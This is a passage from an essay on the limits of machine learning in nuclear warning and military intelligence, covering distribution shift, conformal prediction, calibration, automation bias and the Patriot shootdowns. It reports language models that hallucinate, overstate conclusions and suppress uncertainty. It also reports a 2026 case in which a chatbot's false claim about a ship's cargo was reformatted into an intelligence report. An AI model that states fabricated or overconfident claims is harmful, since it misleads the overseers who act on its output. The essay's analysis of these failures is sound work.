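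David Wolpert's *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996) generalizes this point. Averaged over every conceivable relation between inputs and states, no learning method does better than any other on cases outside its training data. A program therefore needs assumptions, but good ones may still be available, because rockets and earthquakes obey physical laws, while most conceivable relations follow no pattern.

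The second premise is a factual claim, and it isn't true of every task. Distribution shift occurs when the cases a program is used on differ from those it was trained on. A rocket engine burns the same way in war as in peace, so the outbreak of war need not affect a program that recognises plumes. The danger is greater when the crisis changes what a reading means. If an adversary disperses its mobile missiles only before attacks, a program can learn to treat dispersal as a sign of attack. Once the adversary also disperses them out of fear, a satellite picture of dispersed missiles is weaker evidence that an attack is coming.

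### Overlapping readings and lost information

Learning also has a limit when the data have not shifted. Suppose that background readings average 0 and plume readings average 2, both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and both are equally common. The best threshold is halfway between the averages, at 1. About 16 per cent of background readings lie above it, and about 16 per cent of plume readings lie below it. More training can bring a poor program's error rate closer to 16 per cent, but no program that uses only this reading can have a lower one.

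Further sensors can lower the minimum. If each has the same accuracy and its errors are independent of the others', the figures are:

| Independent sensors | Minimum error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 per cent |
| 2 | 8 per cent |
| 4 | 2.3 per cent |
| 9 | 0.13 per cent |

If nine sensors all share the same error, the minimum stays at 16 per cent. On 4 December 2025, the American system ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that never happened. Five seismometers seemed to have detected it. *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), a notice from the US Geological Survey, traces three of the false readings to the same communications fault. The fourth seismometer had malfunctioned, and the fifth had picked up noise in a town.

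A theorem from information theory, the data-processing inequality, makes the limit general. If a program sees the world only through its sensors, then

information in the output about the state ≤ information in the readings about the state

"Information" means how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A program can turn millions of readings into a form that people can use, which may be extremely valuable, but it cannot restore information that the sensors failed to record. If a program sharpens a blurred picture of a truck, the new details come from other trucks in its training data. Those details may be right, because trucks resemble one another, but they are not evidence that this truck has a missile launcher on the back.

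Training a program on what readings usually mean can help it extract more information from them, but the theorem still limits it to the information they contain.

### Proof by testing

A designer might answer that tests can show that a program is reliable, whatever the theory says. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how many tests this takes. If a program has made no errors in *n* independent trials, then with 95 per cent confidence its error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. This is because a program with an error rate of 3 ÷ *n* would have only about a 5 per cent chance of getting through *n* trials without an error.

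To show that the false-alarm rate is below one in a million, a designer needs about 3 million trials without a false alarm. At one check an hour, this would take 342 years. A single false alarm would raise the number to about 4.7 million. Checking more often does not necessarily help, because a thousand readings of the same cloud on the same afternoon are not independent trials. The trials must also resemble the conditions of use. For example, a test that left out the weeks around the equinox could have missed the geometry that probably deceived the Soviet satellite in 1983.

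The rate of missed attacks is even harder to measure, because showing that a program misses fewer than 1 per cent of attacks would require testing it on about 300 of them. Engineers can test whether it detects individual rockets, since there are hundreds of space launches and missile tests to observe, but detecting rockets does not show that the whole system would recognise an attack.

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) argues that even a program with high measured accuracy could occasionally report nuclear missiles that are not there, so somebody would have to check each alarm, and the checking might use up the time the program had saved. The paper also mentions that small changes to an input can mislead a program when they would not mislead a person. Researchers have found such changes in other fields by deliberately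 looking for them, but ordinary trials seldom include them.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Some methods offer a mathematical guarantee even if the program is inaccurate. The best known is conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer (2005) set out in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. It gives a set of answers, such as "missile or fire", instead of a single one.

Suppose a designer has 999 past cases that played no part in training, and wants the set to contain the right answer 95 per cent of the time. She gives each case a score for how badly the right answer fitted the program's output, sorts the scores, and takes the 950th smallest as the cutoff. For a new case, the set includes every answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the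 1,000 places in the combined order, so there is at least a 95 per cent chance that it is among the lowest 950 and the right answer is in the set. This guarantee holds even if the program is bad, but the sets will then be large.

The 95 per cent is an average over all cases. If one case in 10,000 is an attack, a method could leave "attack" out of the set every time one occurs and still be right 99.99 per cent of the time. The designer can require 95 per cent for attacks separately, but then needs at least 19 past attacks to set the threshold. With none, she can keep the guarantee only by including "attack" in every set, which is not much use to a commander.

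The guarantee also fails if the new case comes from a different source than the old ones. The method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) enlarges the sets after each error and shrinks them after each success, which keeps the long-run error rate close to the target however the data change. An earthquake agency could use this method because it soon learns of its errors, but a missile-warning centre could learn whether it misses attacks only when attacks occur. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a guarantee that holds for any shift up to a chosen size. To choose that size, someone must decide how different the next crisis could be, which past data cannot show.

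### Recognising the unfamiliar

A program that could tell when a case was unlike its training data might at least refuse to classify it. Whether it can learn to do so is the subject of Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), *Is out-of-distribution detection learnable?* The program sees only familiar cases in training. In use it must classify the familiar ones correctly and reject the rest, and its total error is:

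(1 − share of unfamiliar cases) × error on familiar cases + share of unfamiliar cases × error on unfamiliar cases

For the program to learn the task in their sense, its error must approach the lowest possible value as training data increase, whatever the unfamiliar cases are. They prove that no method can achieve this in general, and in particular that it is impossible when familiar and unfamiliar cases overlap. If a plume and an unlisted kind of reflection can both give a reading of 163 units, the program must either accept that reading and misclassify some reflections, or reject it and miss some plumes. The better choice depends on how common these reflections are, which can't be estimated from the training data because they contain none.

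The result is less bleak when the two kinds never overlap. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), a longer version, shows that in this case, if the number of possible inputs is finite, the task is learnable if and only if the program can represent every way of sorting them, except perhaps the one that rejects everything. This condition is demanding because twenty yes-or-no features already give about a million possible inputs, and the program would need to be able to accept or reject each one independently.

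*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) turns several of the negative results into positive ones by using a weaker requirement, which lets the necessary amount of training data depend on the unknown situation. A program may then succeed eventually, but nobody can say beforehand how many examples will be enough.

These theorems do not imply that detectors of unfamiliar cases fail in practice. Many work well when the new cases look obviously different, but have trouble with those that look familiar. On 8 June 2026, a magnitude 8.2 earthquake struck near the Philippines, and its waves reached Japan about seven minutes later. According to the Japan Meteorological Agency, the Japanese system misidentified them as a magnitude 5.4 earthquake in northern Miyagi and issued a forecast, though not a public warning. No station in Japan recorded shaking of even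 level 1. Because the agency knows that this earthquake was distant, it can look for better ways to recognise distant earthquakes, and it is now doing so.

### Stated confidence and missing information

A program can also give a probability with each answer. It is calibrated if these probabilities match how often its answers are correct, so that, for example, about 70 per cent of the answers given a probability of 70 per cent are correct. Calibration on past cases does not guarantee calibration on new ones. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) compared several methods on increasingly altered data. Calibration generally got worse as the alterations increased, even for methods that had done well on the original data. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks gave the best results on the altered data.

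Language models matter here because military software now includes them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the original model was very well calibrated on part of a large multiple-choice test, with an average gap of 0.7 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. After further training to make the model more helpful and safer, the gap grew to 7.4 points. Calibration therefore depends on how developers train a model, and a more useful model may be less well calibrated.

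A model should also abstain, meaning decline to answer and say so, when a question lacks necessary information. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models with questions that had no known answer, rested on a false premise or left out an essential fact. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Additional training in step-by-step reasoning made models about 24 per cent worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science, where that training usually helps.

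*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucination partly to tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns more on average than abstaining. If a wrong answer lost nine points, guessing would beat abstaining on average only above a 90 per cent chance of being right. Comparing only correct answers can favour a model that makes far more errors. In OpenAI's figures for two of its models on a test of factual questions, one answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 1 per cent. The other answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 52 per cent.

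Developers have since replaced the models in these tests, so the figures do not describe current ones. But they do show that abstention depends partly on training and incentives, which developers can change. Stadelmann (2026) says in *Lernen in komplexen Systemen* that AI systems cannot distinguish the plausible from the true, and behave confidently even when wrong. This is too broad, because a well-calibrated model's low confidence is a useful warning. But it does apply when a model relies on a file that omits a fact without any sign of a gap, as the file on the school in Minab did.

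### Simulation, better sensors and human judges

Engineers can create training examples without waiting for an attack. They can calculate how a plume would look from a given satellite, simulate an attack with a thousand missiles and train a program on the result. Because physical laws also apply in situations nobody has seen before, this weakens the second premise for sensor tasks such as estimating a missile's path. But a simulation contains only the causes that engineers have put into it, so it will omit sunlight on high clouds if nobody thought of it. Engineers also cannot derive from physical laws how many missiles an adversary would fire first. They must assume a number, and the program will learn it as if it were a fact.

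Better sensors are a more direct remedy because they add information about the event itself. With the backup satellite that the Soviet Union apparently introduced after 1983, a warning system could tell a reflection from a plume more reliably than with any amount of training on the first satellite's data. Bläsius and Siekmann still expect uncertainty to grow, because warning systems will have to tell apart more objects, including drones, satellites and burning space debris. They give no measurements to support this, and improvements in sensors could outweigh the growing variety. However, even a perfect picture of five rising missiles would not show whether a government had ordered their launch.

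The most serious objection to the argument is that it applies equally to people. An officer's judgement also depends on what she sees, what she has learned and what she assumes, and in a new kind of crisis her assumptions also determine her conclusion. Bläsius and Siekmann concede this. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer human judgement to a machine's. The choice should depend on which makes fewer or less harmful errors in a given task.

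An agency can answer that question for earthquakes by counting, but for missile attacks it can count only false alarms, not misses. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, argue that systems can equal or surpass people on average and still fail in ways that seem nonsensical to a person. A person and a program that fail on different cases can sometimes catch each other's mistakes. Clingendael Spectator's *Will humans and/or machines save us from nuclear doomsday?* accordingly calls the choice between them a false dichotomy. How well they work together depends on how people respond to what the program reports.

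Programs also repeat their errors more exactly than people do. Bläsius and Siekmann point out that human decisions are unpredictable because they can depend on who is on duty and that person's state of mind. But if every command post runs the same program, a signal that misleads the program at one post will mislead it at all the others.

### The airliner and the five missiles

Bläsius and Siekmann thought that a machine might not have shot down Ukrainian flight PS752 in 2020, but might have treated the Soviet alarm of 1983 as real. Elsewhere they have stated the second conjecture more firmly.

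The misaligned equipment should not have affected the size of the radar signal, or the aircraft's speed and climb, so a program that relied on these features might well have recognised an airliner. It is less clear that civil flight plans would have helped. The crew's bearings were wrong by about 105 degrees, which would make an aircraft 10 kilometres away appear about 16 kilometres from its true position. A program looking for a flight plan at that position would probably have found none.

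Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program initially assigned equal probabilities to a cruise missile and an airliner, and that a steady climb is 20 times as likely from an airliner. The climb would lower the probability of a missile from 50 to about 5 per cent. If the program also assumed that 95 per cent of airliners match a flight plan and that missiles never do, the lack of a match would raise that probability back to 50 per cent. A better program might have compared several known airliners with their plans, detected that they all seemed to have turned by the same angle, and reported the misalignment. This would have required the flight data, which may never have reached the crew, and a designer who had thought of misaligned equipment.

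In the 1983 case, the automatic part of the Soviet system reported an attack, so the conjecture is true of that machine. A different program might have reached a different conclusion. Petrov's main reason for doubting the alarm, that the United States would not start a war with five missiles, is easy to program as a likelihood. In the earlier example, an officer expects war, and an alarm raises the probability of an attack to 91 per cent. If only 1 per cent of attacks would begin with so few missiles, but 90 per cent of false alarms show so few, the probability falls to about 10 per cent. If 30 per cent of attacks would begin that way, perhaps because the adversary wants to destroy the command centres first, the probability falls only to about 77 per cent.

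No training data could have settled whether 1 or 30 per cent was right. A program using 1 per cent would have agreed with Petrov, and one using 30 per cent would have contradicted him, although both had the same satellite data and calculated correctly. A programmer could have avoided the question by having the computer work out when the sun, the clouds and the satellite would line up. This would have needed no example of an attack, but somebody would have had to think of it before that September.

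## How automated output can hide these limits from overseers

A commander who sees "probability of attack: 77 per cent" on a screen cannot tell from it that the figure would be 10 per cent if a programmer had chosen a different assumption about how many missiles an adversary fires first. The programmer may know this, and the manual may explain it. But an overseer, a person who must check, approve or act on the output, usually has only the output, so any limit she cannot detect from it is hidden from her.

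### Labels, filled gaps and smooth sentences

A threshold hides how close a reading was to the cutoff. If the software labels every source of at least 150 units "bright", readings of 151 and 249 units get the same label, and one of 149 gets none. An operator who sees only the label cannot tell that the source at 151 barely qualified.

Yuval Abraham (2024) reported such a case in *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972. His unnamed sources in Israeli intelligence described a program that rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. One said the number of targets kept changing because it depended on how high a score officers required before calling someone a Hamas operative. With some thresholds, the list included police officers and civil defence workers. Staff had checked a sample and found about one name in ten to be wrong,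 but an officer approving a strike saw only a name on a list, and some officers spent about 20 seconds on each. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, repeats the magazine's description of these officers as a "rubber stamp". The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence.

An estimated value can look exactly like a measured one. When a radar loses an aircraft for a few sweeps, tracking software commonly keeps the symbol moving at the last known speed and direction. An aircraft flying at 240 metres a second covers 4.8 kilometres in 20 seconds. If it turned at a right angle just after the radar lost it, its symbol would be almost 7 kilometres from its true position after those 20 seconds. Many displays mark such a track as an estimate, but the mark is lost if the software sends only the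 position to another command post.

Filling gaps also makes statistics look more certain than they are. Suppose an analyst has 80 measurements, is missing another 20, and replaces each missing one with the average of the 80. The average stays the same, but the usual formula for the margin of error now counts 100 values, 20 of them exactly average. The margin shrinks by about a fifth without any new measurements.

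Written summaries can lose doubt in a similar way. A summary can easily turn "the patients in this trial improved" into "the treatment works". *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten language models. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the original texts, even when asked for accuracy, and their summaries were almost five times as likely as human-written ones to contain such generalisations. Developers have since replaced many of these models, so the rate may have changed. Readers still cannot tell from a sentence without "may" whether the writer had no doubt or left it out.

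### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published on CNN on 18 September, revealed that the report was false and that a chatbot had supplied its central claim.

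The case began with intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. According to the Israeli news site Ynetnews's summary of CNN's account, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered this material into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had an AI program write up this conclusion in the usual format of an intelligence report, and sent out the result.

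The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They found that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had got the cargo wrong, and the operation stopped shortly before it was due to begin.

The second use of AI probably did as much damage as the first. Chip.pl's *Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko* (2026), a Polish commentary, calls the process a kind of authority laundering. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer in a chat window knows what it is and can be wary, but the next person receives a document that looks like a trained analyst's work. The report was "formatted like any other", according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, and commanders treated it as accurate.

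The readers had lost provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and how people or programs had processed it. Provenance determines how much a statement should change anyone's mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer thinks one ship in a hundred on this route carries nuclear components. If a careful analyst is 200 times as likely to report such a cargo when it is there as when it is not, the analyst's report raises the probability from 1 to about 67 per cent. If the same sentence comes from a chatbot for which the ratio is only 10, the probability rises to about 9 per cent.

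Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output too readily and to miss problems it does not flag. That may be true of the analyst, but the commanders could not have trusted a chatbot too much because they did not know one was involved. They trusted the report's format and the office that sent it. Teaching them to be sceptical of AI would therefore not have helped unless the report had also mentioned the chatbot.

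### What the public accounts leave open

The story relies on sources CNN did not name. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four sources said the military had moved to intercept the ship, two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were airborne. The site attributes the two most quoted remarks, that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war", to one source, while The Indian Express attributes them to two. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN, and that Central Command did not immediately answer the news agency AFP.

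CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so it is impossible to say what kind of mistake the chatbot made. It may have made up a plausible statement, which is what most of the coverage means by calling the mistake a hallucination. Or, if the manifest listed one of the many pumps, alloys or electronic parts that have both civil and nuclear uses, the chatbot may have misclassified a real item.

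The accounts also differ on how the classified material reached the chatbot. In most of them, the program drew on signals intelligence in government databases, but the Indian Express reports that the analyst fed the material in. If the program had direct access to the databases, it was presumably a government tool or one connected to government systems. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a government or commercial product. The difference may be small, since a former senior official quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* described the internal tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

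Nobody has published the report, so it may have contained a caveat that its readers missed. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* says it is also unclear what checks came before the operation and whether the analyst had noticed the error. Keating says CNN's account does not explain exactly how the mistake came to light. Two other retellings do offer explanations. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* says officials found inconsistencies in the original data, and The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts. All of these accounts rely on the same CNN investigation, so these explanations may be only reasonable guesses. Perfil adds that the ship's name and the exact date are not public, and that the evidence does not show whether boarding the ship would have led to a clash with China.

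Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, called for the inspectors general of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to investigate this case and the Minab strike. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that their letter relies on press reports and does not independently establish either failure.

One of CNN's sources said that such hallucinations had happened elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, and officials said that no single set of rules governs how to verify AI output. A GAO survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, published in October 2026, gives firmer evidence that oversight is patchy. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). However, some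 of the projects were at an early stage, and the survey covered only ten of more than 300.

People caught the error in time, and a supporter of human oversight can fairly count the case as a success. But the case became public because somebody caught the error, and a false report that nobody questioned would still look true.

### Automation bias in experiments

Even an overseer who knows that a machine produced an output may not check it. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the research, distinguishes omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, from commission errors, in which she follows the aid's wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey found both in beginners and experts, in individuals and teams, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent them. In their view, the main cause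 is that people monitor an automated system badly when other tasks compete for their attention.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while a program monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers noticed only about a third of the program's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. In a further experiment, people whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly every failure.

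Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave 80 students a similar task. Some had a computer aid and others had only the instruments, which were always right. The students knew that the aid could fail:

| Situation | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| The aid failed to mention an event | 59 per cent responded correctly | 97 per cent responded correctly |
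| The aid recommended a wrong action | about 65 per cent followed it | does not apply |

Professionals did little better in a cockpit simulator. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested 25 airline pilots, and every pilot who received a false automatic warning of an engine fire shut the engine down, although they had said beforehand that such a message alone would not be enough. Afterwards, about two thirds remembered at least one further sign of fire that had not been there, much as some of the Vincennes crew remembered a descent. An overseer may therefore sincerely but wrongly say that she checked the other evidence.

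Experience seems to help more when people work in their own speciality. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists both classified about 80 per cent correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists classified about 20 per cent correctly and the very experienced about 45 per cent.

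Following a good aid is often sensible. If a program is wrong once in 10,000 cases and each check takes a minute, an overseer who checks everything will spend about a week of round-the-clock work on each error she finds. The psychologist Neville Moray argued that researchers should not call people complacent unless they check less often than an ideal observer would, so a low rate of checking proves little by itself. But this does not excuse the results above, because the correct instruments were in plain view and the participants had been told to use them. An overseer also needs to know the error rate to judge how often to check, and she cannot know it for missed missile attacks.

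### Nine countries and one aircraft task

Most of these experiments come from aviation and medicine. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) used a military task, and tested representative samples totalling 9,000 adults in Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system, with a description of the adviser's competence. The researchers recorded whether respondents changed their answers.

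People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on how difficult the identification was and how competent the adviser sounded.

The study compares different people rather than following the same people as they learn more, and its respondents were members of the public with nothing at stake. It therefore does not show that a short course on AI makes officers too trusting. The result does suggest that a system's description matters, which is a concern if the overseer gets that description from the manufacturer.

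### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer tracks and classifies objects and recommends which to engage. On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado bomber returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

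According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), designers had based the Patriot computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles on the many types available worldwide. The criteria were therefore very broad, and the Tornado's descent towards the airfield met them. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming towards them, but the symbol did not show how broad that category was.

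The crew's other evidence was also weak. They interrogated the aircraft electronically and got no reply, but the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery was still waiting for communications equipment, so it had no direct link to the wider picture of the airspace. The crew had about a minute to decide. They were fully trained, but their training was in recognising general threats rather than identifying false alarms. The inquiry believed that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

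On 2 April a Patriot shot down an American Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a commander ordered the launchers made ready in case they had to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready. The people in charge could not tell from the display that the missile did not exist, or that their order would amount to a decision to shoot.

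An official American review, the *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Patriot System Performance* (2005), found that the system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended more operator involvement, with changes to software, displays and training. John Hawley (2017), an army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, adds in *Patriot Wars* that tests had revealed the system's tendency to misclassify targets long before the war. Neither the software nor the crews' training took proper account of this.

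Patriot batteries engaged about eleven targets in the war. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles, apparently engaged successfully, and two were allied aircraft. The system's designers had set it up for heavy missile attacks, in which a slow human check could have led to deaths. But there were thousands of allied flights and very few missiles, so even a small tendency to misclassify aircraft was dangerous.

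### What a model knows and what its users believe

A language model can have information about its own reliability that does not appear in its answer. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, and the probability of the chosen option is a measure of its confidence. The user normally sees only the answer and an explanation.

*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compares models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. About 300 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and estimated how likely each was to be correct, without seeing the models' internal confidence. When the answers came with the models' ordinary explanations, participants overestimated their accuracy and were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers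 from wrong ones. The models' own probabilities were more accurate on both measures. Longer explanations made participants more confident, although the answers were no more accurate.

The researchers then rewrote the explanations to match the model's confidence, so that a low-confidence answer began with a phrase such as "I am not sure". People's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The usual wording had hidden information that the model already contained.

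Readers may give less weight to an automated system's doubt when it is worded impersonally. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Intelligence reports are usually impersonal, so rewriting a chatbot's answer as one could weaken a warning even if the report still states the doubt.

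Developers may also have unintentionally trained their models not to express uncertainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that the people whose ratings help to train language models tended to mark down answers that expressed it. The models tested rarely expressed uncertainty unprompted. When they were asked to, their confident answers were wrong 47 per cent of the time on average. These are older models, and the figure depends on the difficulty of the questions, but the incentive to sound confident remains wherever people prefer confident answers.

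### Human staff hide doubt too

Intelligence officers were hiding doubt behind vague wording long before chatbots existed. In 1951 an American estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant a chance of about 65%. A State Department official had taken the phrase to mean a much lower chance. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

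People have also removed caveats without AI when rewriting a document for a new audience. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies produced a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons and a public version. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the public version had left out phrases such as "we judge" that marked statements as opinions. Readers of the two versions got different impressions of how much the agencies knew.

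Jacquelyn Schneider, a former air force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad officers had always failed to mention or even question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of the data's origin. The ship case fits her description, because a person asked the question, accepted the answer and sent out the report. But an analyst who writes a report by hand has to decide what to put in each sentence, and a colleague can ask her why.

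A program can in principle do better than Kent's colleagues. A designer can make it write "likely" for every probability between 55 and 80 per cent and for nothing else, and it will apply that rule the same way at any hour. It can also store every estimate so that an auditor can later compare the estimates with events. People struggle to keep up either practice. But consistent estimates can still be wrong, and commanders may take their consistency as a sign of quality.

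Software can also show an overseer what is missing. It can put the date of the last check beside each record, draw an estimated track as a dotted line, and list the sensors that have not reported. If the ship report had carried the line "cargo identified by language model; nobody has compared this with the manifest", its first reader might have stopped it. This method fails for gaps that the software cannot detect, such as the missing analyst's note in the Minab case. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the note was in a system that did not exchange data with the others.

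### Whether showing doubt improves decisions

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) found that giving a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, and less than saying in words that a figure was uncertain. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total, and one of the experiments was on the BBC's news website. The results give little support to the fear, sometimes held by officials, that people will stop trusting a source that admits doubt.

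Showing people the uncertainty in a forecast can also improve their decisions. In *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) asked people to decide each night whether to pay for salting the roads. Those who saw the probability of frost decided better than those who saw only the predicted temperature, and they lost less trust after a forecast was wrong. As in a warning officer's work, false alarms and misses had different consequences, but the participants had time to think and many nights to learn from.

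In other experiments, people understood the uncertainty and still decided no better. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had people predict other people's incomes with the help of an AI. When participants saw the AI's confidence in each case, they followed it more when its confidence was high and less when it was low. Their accuracy hardly improved because they tended to be wrong in the same cases as the AI, and a warning that the AI may be mistaken helps only people who have another way to find the answer.

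In *Effects of Visualizing Uncertainty on Decision-Making in a Target Identification Scenario*, Riveiro, Helldin and colleagues (2014) gave 22 experienced air traffic operators a simulated surveillance task and showed half of them how uncertain the sensor data were. Those operators needed fewer attempts than the others to reach a final identification, and they labelled fewer aircraft hostile or suspect. Whether fewer such labels are an improvement depends on how many of the aircraft really were hostile. With 11 people in each group, the study could easily have missed moderate differences.

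In the most encouraging test under time pressure, 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a flight simulator with an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006, *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*). Ice on the wing and ice on the tail require almost opposite responses, and a pilot who chooses the wrong one can stall. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half also saw its confidence change from moment to moment. The second group had fewer stalls and was more likely to reverse a response that was not working.

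Those pilots could see within seconds whether the aircraft had recovered. An officer who fires a missile cannot undo it, and one who waits may learn the truth too late. Time pressure also changes how people use an aid. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) gave people logic puzzles to solve with several kinds of AI assistance. The kinds that worked best without a time limit did not always work best with one, and the results differed between people who tended to over-rely on the AI and those who did not.

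Designers can also force people to think before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this with 199 participants in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), using designs such as making people decide first or wait for the AI's suggestion. People using these designs followed fewer wrong suggestions than those who simply received an explanation, but they disliked the designs that helped them most. Such a delay matters little for an intelligence report about a ship that is days from port, but for a Patriot crew with one minute, it uses up part of the time in which new data might arrive.

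All of these displays depend on the stated confidence being right. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, gave people an AI whose confidence did not match its accuracy. Most did not notice, and they followed the overconfident version too often. Participants recognised the mismatch when the researchers told them how well the AI was really doing, but many then rejected its good advice along with the bad.

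## Choosing an action when the evidence does not settle the question

Stanislav Petrov's reluctance to be responsible for millions of deaths was a good reason to demand strong evidence before treating the alarm of September 1983 as real, though it was not evidence that the alarm was false. An officer's beliefs should depend on her prior and her evidence, but her actions should also depend on how much harm each possible mistake would do. A probability of attack that justifies telephoning another command post may be far too low to justify launching a missile.

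### The cost threshold

Suppose an officer must either act on an alarm or not. Call the probability that the threat is real *p*, the cost of acting on a false alarm *F*, and the cost of not acting on a real threat *M*. If correct choices cost nothing, the average costs are:

expected cost of acting = (1 − *p*) × *F*

expected cost of not acting = *p* × *M*

Acting is better if the first figure is lower than the second, which gives the rule:

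act if *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

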